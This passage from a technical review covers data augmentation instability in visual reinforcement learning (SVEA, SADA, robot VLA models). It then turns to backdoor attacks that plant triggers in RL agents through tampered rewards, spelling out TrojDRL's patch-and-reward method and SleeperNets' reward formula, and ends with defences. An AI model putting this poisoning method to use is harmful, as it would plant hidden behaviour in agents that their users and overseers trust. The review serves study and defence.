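| 6/255 | 10.05% | 86.48% | 86.89% |
| 8/255 | 9.85% | 46.57% | 86.32% |

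The figures are clean accuracy. The penalty took 15.5 minutes and adversarial training took 36.8, so the penalty was a faster substitute against the two weaker perturbations. Zhao and colleagues think a strong perturbation is easy enough to learn without extreme weights. If so, a search for outlying weights would also miss a conspicuous trigger such as a checkerboard.

FGSM training strengthened Weng's patch less than PGD training did. A collapse partway through could explain this, since the network would then learn much as it does in ordinary training. A weaker search for adversarial examples could also explain it, even without a collapse.

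A collapse could be more harmful if the trigger is a faint blended one. In Gao's tests, random noise was much less effective against such triggers than worst-case perturbations. FGSM perturbations become more like noise after a collapse, so the trigger might start to work again. Measuring attack success just before and just after a collapse would test this.

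## Reinforcement learning, where augmentation alone can destabilise training

The classifiers that collapsed during training were trained on adversarial examples from one-step attacks, but a reinforcement learning agent that learns from images can fail under ordinary random augmentation alone.

In reinforcement learning, an agent sees an observation s, takes an action a, and receives a reward r and a new observation s′. A value-learning agent estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a, with later rewards counting for less. Training moves each estimate towards the target

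r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the agent values a move to the left at 50. It moves left, earns a reward of 1, and values the best next action at 52. With γ = 0.99 the target is 1 + 0.99 × 52 = 52.48, so training raises the estimate of 50 a little. The 52 comes from the agent's own network, or from a slightly older copy of it, so an error in one estimate spreads to others.

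### Noisy targets and the maximum

Cropping or recolouring a picture of a bird doesn't change the label a classifier learns from. In reinforcement learning, the target can depend on the network's own estimate of the value of the next observation, s′, so augmenting s′ can change the target. Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the network values the best action at 52. If recolouring s′ changes that value to 49 or 56, the target changes from 52.48 to 49.51 or 56.44. The agent then has to fit a target that changes with every random alteration.

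Taking the maximum can turn this noise into a bias. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 50, and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Each estimate is right on average, but the maximum favours whichever action the network happens to overrate, so it is too high by an average of σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. Averaging the maxima over many alterations doesn't remove this bias, because each maximum is too high on average.

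If this happens at every step, the errors add up. A total bias B must satisfy

B = γ(B + 0.56σ)

which gives B ≈ 56σ for γ = 0.99. With σ = 2, a single maximum is too high by about 1.1, but the accumulated bias is about 112, more than twice the true value of 50.

Real agents should usually show less bias than this example. An altered image may raise the estimates for both actions together, and this shared noise adds no bias. The bias also shrinks when one action is clearly better. Some agents use one network to choose the action and another to value it, which would remove the bias in this example if their errors were independent. Agents that control continuous movements cannot score every possible action, so a second network, the actor, proposes one and the value network, the critic, scores it.

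### A clean target for altered images

In *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) studied the problem in DrQ, an actor-critic agent that already trains on images shifted by a few pixels. They added six stronger augmentations, one at a time, on five simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. Most made DrQ learn much more slowly. DrQ had particular difficulty with random convolution, which passes the image through a layer with random weights and so changes its colours and textures.

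They gave two causes. Altering the next observation increased the variance of the targets, and training only on altered images made the task too hard to learn, which also made the estimates for ordinary images worse. Their diagnosis doesn't mention upward bias from taking a maximum, and the algorithm they tested, soft actor-critic, doesn't take a plain maximum.

Their remedy, SVEA, computes the target y from the unaltered next observation and trains the critic on both versions of the current one:

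α(Q(s, a) − y)² + β(Q(s_aug, a) − y)²

The weights α and β are usually both 0.5. In the earlier example, the network learns to output 52.48 for both the ordinary and the recoloured image, so the target works more like a classifier's label. The actor trains only on ordinary images, but it shares its first layers with the critic, so it can benefit from what those layers learn.

SVEA learned faster than DrQ in 27 of 30 combinations of task and augmentation. Hansen and colleagues also tested the agents with colours that had not appeared in training. Averaged over the five tasks, DrQ with small shifts only received a total reward of 603 per episode, and SVEA with random convolution received 895.

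| Training | Reward in training | Reward with new colours |
|---|---|---|
| Small shifts only | 892 ± 65 | 520 ± 91 |
| Random convolution on all images | 560 ± 158 | 569 ± 139 |
| Clean target, altered current image | 596 ± 55 | 569 ± 139 |
| Altered target, both versions of current image | 872 ± 53 | 605 ± 148 |
| SVEA | 833 ± 91 | 760 ± 145 |

Training on both versions restored the training reward, while a clean target alone hardly changed it. The clean target seems to have helped mainly with the new colours, and only when combined with the mixed images. These results cover one task with five runs per row, and two rows have identical test results, which may be a copying error. Still, they suggest that noisy targets were not the main reason for slow learning here.

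When a simulated robot had to push a cube to a mark, DrQ succeeded 76% of the time in the training surroundings and 26% in changed surroundings. Applying random convolution to all images reduced these rates to 13% and 12%, while SVEA reached 72% and 48%. DrQ could match SVEA's learning speed by averaging over more altered copies, but this took about six times as long.

### Disputes over the cause and the remedy

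Hu, Jiang and Weng (2024), in *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, questioned whether high variance was the problem. When they used random convolution in the target, the target's variance did not rise much, but the trained critic had a much larger bias. Random convolution can produce infinitely many versions of an image, compared with 81 for a shift of up to four pixels in each direction. They suggest that the network needs more updates to learn that such different images have the same value, and more updates per step helped. The 2025 review *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* still gives high variance in value estimates as an example of how strong augmentation disrupts training.

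Hu and colleagues also penalised the agent when its behaviour or value estimates changed with the alteration. In the walking task, this reduced the standard deviation of the targets from 0.936 with SVEA to 0.530. The reward with distracting video backgrounds rose from 450 to 508, a difference smaller than the spread between runs.

SVEA also has trouble with augmentations that move pixels. *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen, 2024) argues that its actor can cope with altered images only if the layers it shares with the critic give the same output for them as for the originals. Those layers can learn to ignore colour, but their output changes when the image rotates. Even with colour changes, the critic's later layers may learn to compensate instead, which doesn't help the actor.

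Their method, SADA, therefore trains the actor on altered images as well, but lets the critic judge the resulting action from the ordinary image:

actor loss = −Q(s, π(s_aug))

Here π(s_aug) is the actor's action for the altered image. The actor also trains on unaltered images, and the targets are still computed from unaltered images only. Almuzairee and colleagues report much better stability and generalisation than with SVEA across both kinds of alteration.

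Grooten and Vanschoren (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the actor in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*. They trained two large robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. During training updates, they blended each observation half and half with a random photograph. The table gives success rates on the training tasks and on versions with changed lighting, camera positions and other visual details.

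| Images altered for | π0.5: training tasks, changed tasks | GR00T N1.5: training tasks, changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.8%, 56.7% | 42.0%, 27.0% |
| Neither | 93.2%, 73.9% | 95.4%, 66.0% |
| Actor and critic | 0.8%, 0.1% | 0.2%, 0.1% |
| Actor only | 11.0%, 4.3% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Critic only | 98.0%, 81.7% | 97.4%, 66.0% |

Altering the actor's images destroyed skills the models had before this training. Altering only the critic's images was safe and helped π0.5. For GR00T N1.5, random shifts instead raised success on the changed tasks to 76.0%.

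Grooten and Vanschoren suspect that this collapse happened because the altered images led the actor to bad actions, which made the training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limit too many updates. This is a different cause from noisy value targets. PPO compares how likely an action is now with how likely it was when the robot took it, and limits updates when the two differ too much. Suppose the model gave an action a probability of 0.5 for the ordinary image but gives it only 0.1 for the blended one. The ratio is 0.2 before the weights have changed.

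Grooten and Vanschoren attribute the conflict with SADA to the difference between large robot models and small networks. But SADA's actor loss contains no such ratio, so the choice of algorithm could also explain it. They trained each configuration only once and estimated the noise by evaluating the same finished model twice, which does not measure how much results vary between training runs. The collapses are too large and consistent for that variation to matter much, but the gains from altering the critic's images are less certain.

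Mild augmentation often helps. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains agents to operate an instrument for studying crystals, random shifts clearly improved learning with both algorithms tested. Strong augmentation is risky in agents that learn a model of their environment. In *VIGOR* (2026), a variant that used strong augmentation throughout, without a stable reference, scored 551 ± 378 on the easier tests, compared with 864 ± 155 for the full method.

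### Planting a trigger through rewards

An attacker can tamper with an agent's rewards, since its training data contain no labels to falsify. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) did this in *TrojDRL* to actor-critic agents learning six Atari games. They put a 3×3 patch in the top left corner of some observations, then changed the reward to +1 if the agent took the attacker's chosen action and to −1 if it didn't. A stronger version of the attack also replaced some of the agent's actions during training.

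Tampering with 20,000 of the 80 million training observations (0.025%) was enough to make the agents take the chosen action at least 99% of the time when the patch was in view. In the game Breakout, they lost a life after about 25 observations with the patch, compared with 723 for an untampered agent. Without the patch, they lasted about as long as the untampered agent.

Fixed rewards do not always work, as Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) show in *SleeperNets*. Suppose the chosen action ends the game, while another leads to a position worth 10. With γ = 0.99, the chosen action is worth 1 and the other is worth −1 + 9.9 = 8.9, so the agent learns to avoid the chosen action. Their attack subtracts the value of what comes next:

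reward = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

The first term is 1 for the chosen action a⁺ and 0 for any other, and V(s′) is the value of the next position. The other action is now worth 0 − 9.9 + 9.9 = 0, and the chosen one is still worth 1. The attack also corrects the reward for the previous step so that the agent behaves normally elsewhere. The attacker waits until an episode ends to estimate V(s′), then edits the record before the agent learns from it.

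Rathbun and colleagues compared this with two older attacks on PPO agents. Attack success here means the probability that the agent takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger is in view.

| Environment | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging onto a motorway | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% |
| Robot navigation | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% |
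| Car racing | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% |
| Breakout | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Q*bert | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% |

When the trigger was absent, the SleeperNets agents still earned at least 96.5% as much reward as untampered ones. In Breakout, the attacker needed to alter only 0.001% of the observations. The comparison used weaker versions of the older attacks that could not change the agent's actions, and it gave BadRL a hand-made trigger. All three attacks need access to the training process, which is more access than an attacker needs to add images to a dataset.

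Other attacks don't need a patch. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes an attack triggered by an opponent's sequence of moves. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) hides the backdoor in the software that stores the agent's experience, so retraining with the same software reintroduces it. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) uses printed triggers against a real wheeled robot, where the attacker can change the camera image but not the other sensor readings.

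### Defences against these triggers

Kiourti and colleagues tried defences designed for classifiers. Activation clustering failed because the poisoned observations were too rare to form their own group. Even when they made up 10% of the sample, they were grouped with clean ones. Spectral signatures have a further problem, because a developer who removes suspicious observations has no correct labels for retraining. Sending the agent back to the environment could expose it to new poisoned observations. Neural Cleanse recovered a pattern close to the real patch when the trigger caused a single action chosen by the attacker, but failed when it caused random actions.

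Most newer defences work while the agent is in use. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) looks for unusual shifts in the agent's action probabilities and suppresses actions that seem to come from a backdoor. *Plan2Cleanse* uses Monte Carlo planning, which simulates possible futures before the agent acts. *PolicyGuard* (2026) checks individual steps, because an earlier defence, SHINE, could identify suspicious steps only after a whole episode had finished. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) looks for signs of the trigger inside the network.

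A limited search found no study that tests data augmentation or adversarial training against backdoor triggers in reinforcement-learning agents, so it is unknown how well they work there. The studies of SVEA, SADA and the robot models involved no attacker, and neither TrojDRL nor SleeperNets tested altered images as a defence.
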